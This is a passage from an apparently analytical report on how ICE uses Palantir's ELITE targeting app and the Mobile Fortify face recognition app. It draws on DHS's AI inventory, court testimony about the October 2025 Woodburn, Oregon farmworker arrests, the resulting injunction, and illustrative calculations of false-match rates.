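DHS's 2025 inventory classifies ELITE as "Presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", so ICE does not have to apply the stricter risk controls that federal policy requires for high-impact AI. DHS gives three reasons for the classification: ELITE's outputs are "limited to normalized address data", they are not a principal basis for action, and officers review and validate them before acting.

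The first reason is wrong as a description of the whole app, because officers also get a score, a dossier, a map and lists of people. Elsewhere in the same entry, DHS describes the outputs as "enriched leads that include AI-extracted addresses", which covers more than addresses.

DHS could be right on a narrower reading. The inventory covers AI, and the only AI that DHS describes in ELITE is the language models that extract addresses. Drawing a shape on a map does not require AI, and a score based on source and date might come from a simple formula. The entry and the guide would then both be accurate, because the entry describes the language models and the guide describes the app around them. But a reader of the inventory would not learn that ELITE scores addresses or lets officers select people by area, which are the functions most likely to affect where officers go. Feng and Stanley conclude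 that the entry significantly understates what the product does.

Whether ELITE's output is a principal basis for action depends on the action. If officers use it to find a man with a final removal order, the order is the legal basis for arresting him, and the address only helps them reach him. DHS's claim is reasonable in that case, although the address could still be decisive if officers would not otherwise have found him.

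The claim is harder to defend when officers are choosing where to go. Testifying in December 2025 about an operation in Oregon, a deportation officer identified in court records as JB said that ELITE shows "how many people are living in this area" and how likely they are to be there. JB said officers would go to "a more dense population" rather than to a house with one pin and a likelihood of about 10 percent. This is sworn evidence that the output influences where officers go, and ELITE seems to matter most at this step. DHS could answer that sending a team to a neighborhood has no legal effect on anyone until the team stops somebody. That may fit the policy's wording, but it doesn't address how officers chose the neighborhood.

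JB's testimony also conflicts with Palantir's account. The company told EFF that ELITE is for finding the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final removal orders or serious criminal charges, and not for ranking places by how many people ICE might detain there. Both could be sincere, since Palantir was describing the tool's purpose and JB was describing how officers use it. But ELITE's built-in features, a heat map and a way to select everyone inside a shape, let officers use it on whole areas. JB's testimony cannot establish how common this is across the country.

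DHS's third reason, human validation, has some support in the guide, which tells users to do "due diligence on each target to confirm removability". Removability means that the law allows ICE to deport the person, so an officer could confirm it and still go to the wrong address. Palantir says that ELITE includes information relevant to removability, such as whether a court has put a removal on hold. DHS gives no figures on how many leads officers review or reject. In an operation that starts from a dense area, officers may also meet people who were never leads, and nobody can have validated them in advance.

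### On every officer's phone, without a published privacy assessment

Five ICE officials from different regions told Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, that ICE issues every deportation officer a phone with ELITE already on it. This is good evidence that individual officers have the tool, but not of how many open it or act on what they see.

Loftus says the app arrived on the phones during the enforcement surge in Minneapolis last winter. Some officers had it earlier. DHS says ELITE became operational on June 7, 2025, and JB's team was using it in Oregon that October. The wider release came while ICE was hurriedly adding more than 12,000 employees. One officer hired during that period said ELITE was among the first applications new officers received, and that they could use it without full background clearance. All five officials said colleagues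 with incomplete background checks were still working in their regions, some nearly a year after being hired.

ICE has not published a privacy impact assessment for ELITE, although Loftus says the law requires one. Agencies use these assessments to explain what personal information a system collects, why they need it and how they will protect it. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior DHS official, said that ELITE had not gone through the usual process for preventing abuse and protecting privacy. She also warned that unvetted officers could misuse the data.

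A second privacy law, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, may also apply. It covers certain programs that compare records from different agencies. The agencies must have a formal agreement, and they must notify a person and let that person verify the information before acting against them. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues think ELITE might qualify but say too little is public to be sure. They found no public agreement and no clear sign that ICE had notified anyone. If the law applies, a person could correct a wrong address before officers arrived. But ICE would also have to alert people it was planning to arrest, so it has a strong reason to dispute that the law applies.

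The advocacy group Just Futures Law has sued ICE and DHS for records about Palantir's tools. 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE* reports that the group is asking for the Palantir contracts, ICE's agreements with other agencies, and training material on ImmigrationOS. The agreements could show which agencies supply addresses and what limits those agencies set on how the addresses are used.

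## The Woodburn arrests of October 2025

JB testified about ELITE because a judge wanted to know how ICE came to arrest a farmworker in Woodburn, Oregon, on October 30, 2025. Woodburn is a largely Latino city south of Portland where many residents work on farms. ICE arrested more than 30 people in the area that day. Lawyers for one of them, a woman identified in court papers as M-J-M-A-, filed a habeas petition that same day, asking a federal court to decide whether ICE was holding her lawfully.

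Her case, M-J-M-A- v. Wamsley (also captioned M-J-M-A- v. Hermosillo), became a class action. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered the officers involved in her arrest to testify in person. The government called nine witnesses over two days in December, according to Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. Their testimony makes this the best-documented case of ICE using several automated tools leading up to a single arrest.

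### Eight arrests a day

JB normally works in Colorado but was in Oregon for Operation Black Rose, which ran from late September 2025 to March 1, 2026. ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, said the operation involved more than 100 federal officers and led to more than 1,100 arrests, according to OPB's *Portland immigration operation spanned months, included 100 ICE agents* (2026).

JB's team of nine to 12 agents had a goal of eight arrests a day. He testified that they received it orally, "not in writing", according to The Daily Beast's *ICE agents bare surveillance tech use in deportation frenzy*. When M-J-M-A-'s lawyer asked JB whether he had complied with the "quota", the government's lawyer objected to the word. Kasubhai allowed the question, and JB confirmed that he had met the target, IBTimes UK reports.

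That July, government lawyers in another case had denied that immigration agents had a nationwide quota of 3,000 arrests a day, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Report ICE directed to increase arrests to meet daily quotas*. Both statements could be true, since a supervisor can set a target for one team without a national quota.

It is less clear how many other teams had the same target. Innovation Law Lab, the nonprofit that represents M-J-M-A-, estimated that eight arrests per team would add up to about 50 a day across Oregon. The University of Washington's *New data on PNW immigration enforcement reveal powerful surge in late 2025* (2026) counted 1,174 people in Oregon arrest reports from October through December, or about 13 a day. Some teams may have had a lower target or none, worked only some days, or fallen short.

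Every arrest counts the same toward a daily target, so a team is more likely to meet it by going where many possible targets live than by spending the morning looking for one man who may have moved. That gave JB's team a reason to use ELITE's map to find dense areas, as he described.

### Who chose the apartment complex

On the morning of October 30, officers parked three unmarked vehicles outside an apartment complex in Woodburn. Accounts differ on why they went there. IBTimes UK reports that ELITE had flagged the neighborhood. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* cites testimony that agents went there after receiving "intelligence" from ICE's Portland field office.

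The two accounts are compatible if someone at the field office found the complex in ELITE and passed on the address. The officers would then have relied on ELITE's output without necessarily opening the app. But the field office could also have learned of the complex from a tip or an earlier arrest.

In his written opinion of February 27, 2026, Kasubhai concluded that officers targeted Woodburn and similar towns because many agricultural workers lived there, Biometric Update reports. That fact about Woodburn is well known in the region. If it was the reason officers went there, they might not have needed ELITE to choose the town, though the tool could still have helped someone choose this complex over others.

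The testimony shows that officers consulted ELITE during the Oregon operation, but not whether anyone relied on it to choose this site. ELITE's logs may be better evidence if they show whether the field office or the arrest team viewed Woodburn on the map before October 30. JB's records may be less helpful. In September 2026, Kasubhai authorized written questions and depositions about "missing data from Agent JB" and any attempts to recover it. The docket does not describe the missing data.

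### "Immigration nexus"

One officer described ELITE as a map, "kind of like Google Maps", that shows people with an "immigration nexus". According to Biometric Update's account of the opinion, testimony established that "immigration nexus" could mean little more than some earlier contact with immigration authorities. The label could apply to people who had immigrated lawfully and later become citizens.

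This makes it more likely that the phrase describes the people on ELITE's map as well as the results of license plate lookups. It also conflicts with Palantir's statement that ELITE locates foreign nationals who meet the criteria for removal. Palantir should know better than an officer which records the map uses. But the testimony is better evidence of what officers thought a pin meant, and an officer who understood a pin this way had no reason to assume the person was deportable.

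The opinion also highlighted testimony that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". This testimony does not establish how often the leads were wrong, or in what way. The person might have moved, the address might have belonged to someone else, or the person might have had legal status. An old address might only waste an officer's time, while a mistake about status could put a lawful resident in detention. Kasubhai warned that the data could direct agents to people who were in the country lawfully.

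The second named plaintiff, Victor Cruz Gamez, is a 56-year-old grandfather who has lived in the United States since 1999. ICE arrested him on his way home from work two weeks before the Woodburn operation and held him for three weeks, although he had a valid work permit and a pending visa application, according to *ICE agents can’t make warrantless arrests in Oregon unless there’s a risk* (Rush, 2026). The permit and the application would both have left records with immigration authorities. The published accounts of his arrest do not mention ELITE or any other tool.

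### The plate lookup and the white van

In a group message thread, one member of the team called the Woodburn complex "target rich". According to testimony, this meant that several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal or immigration nexus. Agents then picked license plates at random and sent the numbers to another officer, who ran them through a database.

The officers saw a man get into a white van. They ran the plate and concluded that the registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming that the driver was the owner.

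A plate lookup identifies a vehicle's owner, who may not be the person driving, especially if the vehicle is a van that takes several people to work. The lookup gave officers a reason to find out who was driving, but no information about the passengers.

The plate check result is the output from that morning most likely to have been decisive. The officers were checking plates one after another and followed the van after its plate returned a result that interested them. Without that result, they might well have moved on to the next plate.

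There is a good argument that the plate lookup did not determine whom the officers stopped. The team later relied on claims about possible smuggling or trafficking, which Kasubhai called unfounded and pretextual. If officers mainly wanted to arrest farmworkers, they might have followed a van leaving for the fields even if its plate had returned nothing. The best test would be to look at the other vehicles they checked. If they regularly let vehicles go when the lookup found no one of interest, the lookups determined whom they stopped.

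M-J-M-A- was on her way to work when officers pulled over the van in downtown Woodburn, according to her *Petition for Writ of Habeas Corpus* (2025). IBTimes UK reports that the officers smashed a window and pulled her out. Nothing in the reported testimony suggests that anyone was looking for her. Even if ICE had a warrant for the van's owner, that warrant would not have authorized her arrest.

### Two searches of one face

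After the stop, an officer photographed M-J-M-A- and searched for her face with Mobile Fortify, an app that compares a photograph with government records. The app returned what the testimony called a "similar person", and the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned someone else.

She could not be both people, so the officers knew that at least one result was wrong. 404 Media, which obtained a CBP official's testimony about the searches, reported in *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* that both names were wrong. ICE had told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status. Kasubhai noted that only fingerprinting could have made the officers certain who she was.

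The searches came too late to influence the stop, but they could have affected what happened next. An officer might have taken even an uncertain match as a sign that M-J-M-A- had an immigration history, since the app had found a similar face in government records. That would be a poor inference, because a search can return a lookalike for someone who has no record.

Alternatively, the searches may have made no difference. Two conflicting names should have made the officers less confident, yet they kept her in custody. If they would have done the same after a clear match or no match, the search was not decisive. A lawyer could test this by asking whether the team released anyone that day because of what the app returned.

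Officers may have relied on what people told them instead. In another case from that day, officers took a 22-year-old Guatemalan woman from a van while she was on her way to a holly farm. The government argued that she had admitted having no immigration status. She denied this and said she had told officers only her name, where she lived and that she spoke Mam, a Mayan language.

The table grades each of that morning's outputs by the four levels of evidence:

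| Output | Decision it could have affected | Level supported | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELITE's map | Which complex to watch | Consulted | The field office may have chosen the site for other reasons |
| Lookups of other plates at the complex | Whether to keep watching it | Relied on | The team might have stayed anyway, because the field office had sent it there |
| Lookup of the white van's plate | Which vehicle to follow | Relied on, possibly decisive | Officers may have wanted to stop any van carrying farmworkers |
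| First face search | Whether to arrest M-J-M-A- | Consulted | The officer was unsure that the match was her |
| Second face search | Whether to keep her in custody | Consulted | It returned a different person, and officers still held her |

### Tacoma and release

ICE took M-J-M-A- to a detention center in Tacoma, Washington, the same day. It released her within four days, after her lawyers filed the petition and asked for an emergency order.

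Lawyers reached only five of the people arrested that day. By mid-December all five were free, and their detentions had been "deemed unlawful" (Bartholomew, 2025, *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful*). The Guatemalan woman had been under a removal order since 2017, when she was 14. Judge Ann Aiken ruled that ICE could not detain her on that order because the 90-day period for removing her had long since passed. An officer who found the order in a database might have thought it was enough to detain her.

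The five cases, which Stephen Manning of Innovation Law Lab called "a sample" of the rest, are not a random sample because they involve only people whom lawyers could reach. Manning said ICE had denied access to nearly everyone else. The results are a good reason to doubt the other detentions, but they can't show how many were unlawful.

### What the judge prohibited

Kasubhai granted a preliminary injunction on February 4, 2026, and explained it in an opinion on February 27 (2026 WL 562063). He barred ICE from making warrantless civil immigration arrests in Oregon unless the arresting agent first assesses the individual and finds probable cause that the person is likely to escape. ICE must also report its warrantless arrests every 30 days.

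The injunction is based on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts block unlawful agency policies. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, Kasubhai found a pattern of arrests in Oregon made without the legally required assessment of escape risk, and held that this pattern was a policy he could review. The Clearinghouse's summary does not support IBTimes UK's description of the decision as a finding that ICE violated the Constitution.

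The legal defect was therefore the missing assessment, not the use of software. Even if Mobile Fortify had identified M-J-M-A- correctly, officers would still have needed a warrant or a reason to think she would escape before they could get one. The injunction doesn't restrict ELITE, plate lookups or face searches, so officers can use all three to find someone, then get a warrant from a supervisor and make the arrest.

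The government relied mainly on the Lyons memo on warrantless arrests, dated January 28, one week before the hearing. Kasubhai learned of it from news reports and ordered the parties to file it. Government lawyers argued that the memo resolved the issue because it required agents to assess and document the likelihood of escape in every warrantless arrest. Kasubhai replied that it did not match what he had heard about arrests on the street. The memo was also not evidence that officers had assessed anyone's escape risk the previous October.

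### A false report and 13 arrests

Events after the injunction support his doubts. ICE arrested 574 people in Oregon between February 5 and July 31, 504 of them outside jails and prisons, according to WorkersRights.News' *Judge finds ICE "routinely violated" his order against warrantless arrests in Oregon* (2026). ICE's monthly reports listed only 13 warrantless arrests through early August. If that number were right, officers would have had valid warrants for about 97% of the arrests they made in the community.

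At a hearing in September, an officer identified as J.G. described an operation that July. He and his partner sat in a Walmart parking lot in southern Oregon and looked up the license plates of nearby cars. When one matched someone they believed was in the country unlawfully, they quickly got an administrative warrant for the driver. They followed the car to a lake and arrested the driver and his passenger, according to OPB's *Federal judge to decide if ICE violated court order over warrantless arrests* (2026).

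The injunction allows roughly this sequence for the driver. The passenger, like M-J-M-A-, was not the subject of the plate lookup. J.G. claimed in the arrest report that he had known the passenger's name and unlawful status before stopping the car, but he admitted in court that this was untrue. The plaintiffs argued that ICE had issued the passenger's warrant after arresting him.

The government's lawyer called the report a mistake and said she did not think J.G. had acted maliciously. On November 2, 2026, Kasubhai found that J.G. had lied to make the arrest look as if it was based on a warrant. He wrote that this "calls into question the veracity" of every I-213 that ICE officers had completed in Oregon, according to OPB's *‘This is sloppy work’* (2026).

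The ruling matters for tracing a tool's influence. Some arrest reports leave out a search that officers made, but J.G.'s implied that officers already had information about the passenger when they stopped the car. In fact, they did not know who he was.

Kasubhai also found "significantly more" than 13 warrantless arrests. He ordered ICE to hand over unredacted records of every arrest since the injunction, along with body camera footage of arrests from September 1 onward. He did not hold ICE in contempt. He also declined for now to stop ICE from relying on the Lyons memo in Oregon, as Howell had done in Washington, D.C. The plaintiffs can ask again if they find evidence that agents in Oregon used the memo.

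### The appeals

The government appealed the injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 6, 2026. It filed a second appeal on July 6, twelve days after Kasubhai granted full class certification. In August, he refused to suspend his orders during the appeals. As of November 5, the district court's docket showed no decision from the Ninth Circuit, so the injunction remained in force.

Critics had already objected to similar orders in Washington and Chicago. Arthur (2025), in *How Much Say Do Trial-Level Federal Judges Have Over Immigration Arrests?*, cites a 1984 Supreme Court opinion stating that immigration officers can't be expected to write elaborate reports on every arrest. In Oregon, this is an argument against the reporting requirement, but a much weaker one against the requirement to assess escape risk, which Congress wrote into the statute.

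Arthur's other objection, that these judges exceeded limits Congress placed on trial courts in immigration cases, is a greater threat to the injunction. Judge Bade made a similar argument in her dissent in Gonzalez. If the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court accepted it here, officers would still have to assess escape risk before arresting someone without a warrant, but people in Oregon might have to challenge their arrests one at a time.

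## Mobile Fortify: face recognition in the street

CBP developed Mobile Fortify, the app that returned two different people for M-J-M-A- in Woodburn. ICE began using it on May 20, 2025, according to DHS's inventory entry, *Mobile Fortify*. CBP also runs the matching software, which comes from the Japanese technology company NEC, and ICE officers see only the results.

ICE emailed everyone in ERO to tell them to use the app to "identify people whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Agents seem to have used it often. WIRED's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are* cites a claim by lawyers for Illinois and Chicago, which sued DHS in January 2026, that agents had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times. That is over 400 times a day since ICE started using it. The figure may count some people more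 than once, as it would M-J-M-A-, and it does not show how many searches found a match or preceded an arrest.

### From a camera to a removal order

An officer starts a scan by pointing a work phone at someone's face. ICE does not let people decline, according to 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. The outlet obtained the app's Privacy Threshold Analysis, a short document that DHS privacy staff use to decide whether a new tool needs a fuller assessment. The analysis is dated February 2025, three months before the app launched.

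The app sends the photograph and the location of the encounter to CBP, which runs a one-to-many search. Part of the search goes through the Traveler Verification Service, which DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Traveler Verification Service* (2018) describes as part of a system for recording who enters and leaves the country. If the face search finds no match, the officer can use the camera to take contactless fingerprints, which go to IDENT, the same database that receives fingerprints from jails. Officers can also photograph an identity document, and software extracts the text for further checks.

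The privacy document describes fingerprints, the more reliable check, as a fallback for when the face search fails to produce a match. If the face search returns the wrong person, the officer still has a match and so may never take the fingerprints that would correct the error.

After a match, the app shows the officer the person's name, date of birth, nationality and Alien Number, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their removal, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. It also shows a photograph from the person's most recent encounter with CBP, but the software compares the new image with all the pictures CBP has of that person. An officer who checks the match by eye may therefore be looking at a different picture from the one that produced it.

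Published figures for the size of the gallery vary. An ICE memo put it at more than 200 million DHS and State Department records. Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the databases behind the app contain more than 1.2 billion face images. Both figures could be right if a single search covers only some of the images in the connected databases.

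The gallery probably includes many citizens. The State Department issues passports as well as visas, and the *Complaint* (2026) filed by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, describes a CBP platform that can compare images taken in the field with passport photographs. Being in the gallery therefore doesn't indicate that someone is a noncitizen.

According to the privacy document, officers also use the app to check whether a person matches the "Fortify the Border Hotlist", and the app returns additional information only if there is a match. It is not clear who is on the hotlist, or whether the app still works this way.

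### Scores, thresholds and bad photographs

Face recognition software converts a photograph into a list of numbers that describes the face. It then scores how similar that list is to the list for each stored image. The operator sets a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a match. A higher threshold produces fewer matches to the wrong person, but the software also misses more people whose images are stored.

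Some police systems have no strict threshold. They always return the most similar records in the gallery, however weak the resemblance, for a trained examiner to sort through. The public record does not show which method Mobile Fortify uses or where CBP has set any threshold.

Officers also cannot tell from the screen how strong a match is, whereas ELITE gives them a score for each address. The agent who searched M-J-M-A-'s face testified that the app gave no indication of the system's confidence level. "It's just an image, your honor," he said, explaining that he had to compare the eyes, nose, mouth and lips himself.

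Photographs taken in the street are harder to match than those taken at a passport desk because people look away or move, and the light is often poor. Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), notes that the flaws found in CBP's border photographs are even more likely in pictures taken on phones. In Woodburn, M-J-M-A- was handcuffed and looking down, so the agent repositioned her to get his first image. A poor image usually lowers the score for the correct record. The software may then return no match or, if the threshold is low, return a lookalike whose score is now the highest.

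DHS has good results for other uses of face recognition. In January 2025, it reported that its systems for checking travelers' identities worked more than 99% of the time. The lowest success rate was 98%, for volunteers who described themselves as Black, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025).

Those results do not apply to street stops. An airport check compares a cooperative traveler with the photograph on their own ID, which takes one comparison instead of the 200 million in a Mobile Fortify search. The success rate also measures how often the software recognizes the right person, but the more dangerous error for someone an officer has stopped is a match to somebody else. A system can recognize genuine travelers 99% of the time and still make that error far too often in a large search.

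EPIC (2025) and 24 other organizations wrote to DHS that face recognition error rates are higher for women and people of color, citing 2019 and 2023 reports by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that tests this software. The institute did not test Mobile Fortify for those reports. ICE states in the inventory that it did not train, test or evaluate the matching models itself, and refers readers to CBP.

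### One in a billion, 200 million times

A tiny error rate can still produce many false matches in a large gallery. Suppose the gallery contains 200 million images and the software wrongly matches two different people once in every billion comparisons. A thousand searches would then produce about 200 false matches on average. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of the app.

For a person who is not in the gallery, the expected number of false matches is 200 million divided by a billion, or 0.2. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of getting no match is (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)²⁰⁰’⁰⁰⁰’⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of these searches return at least one wrong person.

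Now suppose that officers scan 1,000 people, of whom 700 are in the gallery, and that the software finds 95% of those 700.

| | In the gallery | Not in the gallery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Search returns a match | 665, all correct | 54, all false | 719 |
| Search returns nothing | 35 | 246 | 281 |

About 54 of the 719 matches, or 7.5%, are false. In the table, the 35 people whom the software misses are assumed to get no match, but some of them could match a stranger, which would add about six false matches.

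The share of false matches depends heavily on whom officers scan. If only 200 of the 1,000 people were in the gallery, the software would find 190 of them and return someone else's record for 145 of the other 800. Then 43% of matches would be false, even though the software worked as well as before. An officer can trust a match more if she scans only people she already has reason to think are in the gallery than if she scans everybody at a bus stop.

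Changing the other assumptions has large effects too:

| Assumption | Chance that someone outside the gallery gets a match |
|---|---|
| Original example | 18% |
| The gallery has 1.2 billion images | 70% |
| False matches are three times as common for the person's demographic group | 45% |
| Each person in the gallery has four photographs, which all match or all fail together | 5% |
| CBP sets a stricter threshold that makes false matches ten times rarer | 2% |
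| The app shows only matches to a hotlist with 2 million of the images | 0.2% |

The last row shows why it matters whether the hotlist filter works as the privacy document describes. If it does and the list is short, most false matches would never reach the officer. The few that did would be the most dangerous, because they would point to someone the government wants to remove.

An officer's comparison of the person with the matched photograph is a weaker safeguard than it seems. When the software picks the wrong person out of 200 million images, it does so because the two faces are similar, and an officer comparing them on a sidewalk is checking for that same similarity.

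A search that returns no match is also hard to interpret. In the first table, 35 of the 281 people with no match, or one in eight, are in the gallery. The rest could include a citizen who has never had a passport and someone who crossed the border without meeting an officer. If the hotlist filter applies, a lawful resident with a long immigration history would also get no match. So a non-match cannot show that someone is a citizen, and it is not evidence that they entered unlawfully.

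### Can an officer treat a match as final?

In October 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had described an apparent match in Mobile Fortify as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He added that an officer "may ignore evidence of American citizenship", including a birth certificate, if the app identified the person as a noncitizen. Common Dreams and 404 Media reported his statement.

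Thompson opposes the app and has drafted a bill to restrict it, and his statement is a secondhand account of what officials told him. But the statement is specific, and his committee oversees the department. When 404 Media asked about face scanning, DHS neither supported nor contradicted his account, replying that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods".

DHS's inventory describes the results as "possible matches", which is hard to reconcile with "definitive". The agent in Woodburn called his first result "a maybe" and said of the second, "I don't know." Thompson's account could still be accurate, because he described what officers are allowed to do, and an officer allowed to trust the app over a birth certificate can still doubt a particular match. CBP is more cautious at the border, where, according to EPIC, its officers check identity documents when there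 is a problem with a face match.

A face match connects a person to a record, and the immigration status in that record can be wrong, as the Gonzalez trial showed. A match therefore could not determine immigration status even if the software never made a mistake.

DHS once had a rule, Directive 026-11 (issued in September 2023), that a face match used for identification could not be the "sole basis for law or civil enforcement related actions". The directive also required human examiners to review potential matches before anyone acted on them, according to Biometric Update.

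The directive is probably no longer in force, but the evidence is indirect. It was still on DHS's website on February 14, 2025, and disappeared soon afterwards, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*. When EPIC and the other groups wrote to DHS that November, they asked whether it was still policy. In its July 2026 lawsuit, EPIC alleges that DHS rescinded the directive between February 14 and 19, 2025. EPIC infers this from archived copies of the website and agents' behavior since then, and does not cite a written order. WIRED, which reviewed internal records, also reports that DHS removed its department-wide limits on face recognition.

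Restoring the "sole basis" rule might change little. When asked what had given him probable cause in Woodburn, the agent said that the woman spoke Spanish, that she was with people who appeared to be noncitizens, and that the app had returned a possible match. The first two are weak grounds, but they meant the match was not the sole basis. The requirement for human examiners would constrain agents more, since the agent holding the phone was the only person who reviewed that match.

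### Prompting an arrest, confirming one or ending a stop

A scan can affect an arrest in three ways, and each needs different evidence.

A Mobile Fortify match can prompt an arrest. For example, an officer might stop a man he cannot identify, find a removal order through the app, and arrest him because of it. If the officer would otherwise have let the man go, the match was decisive. ICE's email to its officers describes this kind of use, but is evidence only that the app was available.

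In *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) call face recognition "integral" to last winter's Minnesota operation, which the city of Minneapolis estimates led to 4,000 arrests. They may be right, but the total does not show how many of those arrests began with a face scan. Agents in Minneapolis also had ELITE and could look up license plates.

CBP could investigate this with its own logs. The most useful cases would be people like the 35 in the table, who are in the gallery but whom the software misses, often because of a bad photograph. They have the same kinds of records as the people it finds, so if officers arrested far fewer of them, the matches were probably leading to arrests. But the government usually learns of a miss only by identifying the person later, for example from fingerprints at booking, and it does not book the people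 it lets go.

A scan can also confirm an arrest that officers have already decided to make. M-J-M-A- was in handcuffs before anyone photographed her. After the first search returned a woman named Maria, agents called out "Maria, Maria" to see how she would react. She didn't respond, so they took another photograph. If she had turned her head, they might have counted that as confirmation.

The agent's answer about probable cause shows that he relied on the possible match to justify the arrest, which the order of events alone would not establish. Because a second result conflicted with the first, his answer doesn't show that the match was decisive. If officers cite matches that support an arrest and disregard those that don't, the app strengthens their paperwork without changing whom they arrest. Someone who read only the arrest report could easily conclude that the match had led to the arrest.

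Finally, a scan can end a stop, which is the strongest argument for the app. A citizen without papers might wait hours while officers check her story, but a correct match to her passport record could free her in a minute. In a street video that Common Dreams describes, an officer tells a person, "we just got to verify that."

But the same practice can prolong a stop when someone refuses. Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) correspondence describes the arrest of Mubashir, a 20-year-old Somali American in Minnesota, who refused to be photographed but said he repeatedly offered to show agents the passport on his phone. Agents reportedly held him in their vehicle for an hour, then took him to an ICE facility and scanned his biometrics there. The demand for a scan seems to have lengthened his detention, since agents could have looked at his passport in the street, although other suspicions may also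 have played a part.

When officers scan someone and then let them go, the stop does not usually produce an arrest report or a habeas petition. Court cases therefore provide much more information about scans of people ICE arrested than about scans that helped someone go free. Neither DHS nor its critics can use those cases to determine whether the app increases arrests overall.

Mistakes are hard to count for a similar reason, since most people never learn what name appeared on the officer's screen. The Woodburn searches are the clearest documented misidentification by the app, and they became public because a judge ordered the officers to testify. EPIC's 2025 letter cites another case, in which ICE said it could deport a U.S. citizen and claimed "biometric confirmation" of the person's identity. That case was reported in April 2025, a month before ICE began using Mobile Fortify, so some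 other system must have been responsible. The small number of known errors is not good evidence that errors are rare.

### Citizens in the records

CBP keeps the photographs and fingerprints for 15 years, even if they match nobody or the person is a citizen. According to the privacy document that 404 Media obtained, ICE will "take no action" on people who do not match the hotlist unless circumstances indicate some other violation of law. This exception could cover most immigration arrests, because an officer who suspects that someone is in the country unlawfully already suspects a violation.

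The government has never published a privacy assessment specifically for Mobile Fortify. According to EPIC's letter, the threshold document said the app needed one, but privacy officers at CBP and ICE decided that existing assessments were sufficient. One of those covers a database of people under investigation or subject to removal, but officers use the app on people they know nothing about.

Agents have also scanned people who were watching or protesting against their operations. Nicole Cleland, a citizen and a plaintiff in EPIC's lawsuit, was following what she believed were immigration agents' cars through a Minneapolis suburb in January 2026. A Border Patrol agent walked up to her car, addressed her by name and told her he had "facial recognition". Three days later she received notice that DHS had revoked her membership in Global Entry, which speeds trusted travelers through border checks.

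These are allegations, and the agent's remark does not show how he knew her name. He could have looked up her license plate before he left his car. If he got her name from Mobile Fortify, the app returned information about a citizen, so either she was on the hotlist or the filter described in the privacy document no longer applied.

ICE has since been more open about collecting such data. In April 2026 its acting director, Todd Lyons, wrote to a member of Congress that officers collect "essential biographic and biometric information" about people they deal with, including some they do not arrest. He also wrote that ICE treats this information as an official record. EPIC quotes the letter in its complaint.

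DHS classifies Mobile Fortify, unlike ELITE, as high-impact, but its 2025 inventory, published eight months after ICE started using the app, listed pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment and independent review as still in progress. In the field for potential impacts, DHS wrote that the assessment would identify them. The appeal process was also still in progress, so people had no established way to appeal a wrong match.

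### A dismissed lawsuit and a wider rollout

The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenged biometric scanning, roving patrols and warrantless arrests during Operation Midway Blitz, the enforcement campaign that began in the Chicago area in September 2025. Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case on November 30, 2026. *Isabel’s afternoon roundup* (Miller, 2026) quotes the Chicago Sun-Times' account of the ruling.

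Ellis held that Illinois and Chicago lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had sued after many of the agents had left, which left only "speculation as to possible future alleged misconduct". She did not decide whether scanning faces in the street is lawful, and she wrote that she "does not condone" the administration's actions. The state and city have until February 1 to refile, and she urged them to focus on policies that agents are actively enforcing at that point. Because the case ended early, nobody has had to prove or disprove the claim of 100,000 scans.

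EPIC's case is more likely to uncover facts about specific scans, because each of its three individual plaintiffs describes an encounter with agents. But it concerns the surveillance of observers and protesters, so it may reveal little about how matches affect immigration arrests.

The technology has also spread to local police. ICE authorizes state and local officers to do some immigration enforcement under 287(g) agreements. In November 2025 CBP launched an app for these officers called Mobile Identify. After a scan, it displayed an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go. This version comes closest to making the decision itself, because the local officer would receive an instruction without the evidence behind it. The app was available until December 2025, according to *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act*, the House Homeland Security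 Committee Democrats' summary of Thompson's bill.

The bill would restrict both apps to ports of entry and ban DHS from sharing them with other police forces. It would also require DHS to destroy images of citizens within 12 hours instead of keeping them for 15 years.

ICE has been extending face recognition to local police. A second app, the ICE Task Force Module, launched for them in September 2025, according to a privacy document that became public in June 2026. It is probably Mobile Fortify under another name, according to Biometric Update. Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that ICE planned to offer the app to potentially more than a thousand agencies. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) put the plan at over 1,200 police departments in 32 states, with a gallery of 250 million images.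 Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reported that some departments already have access.

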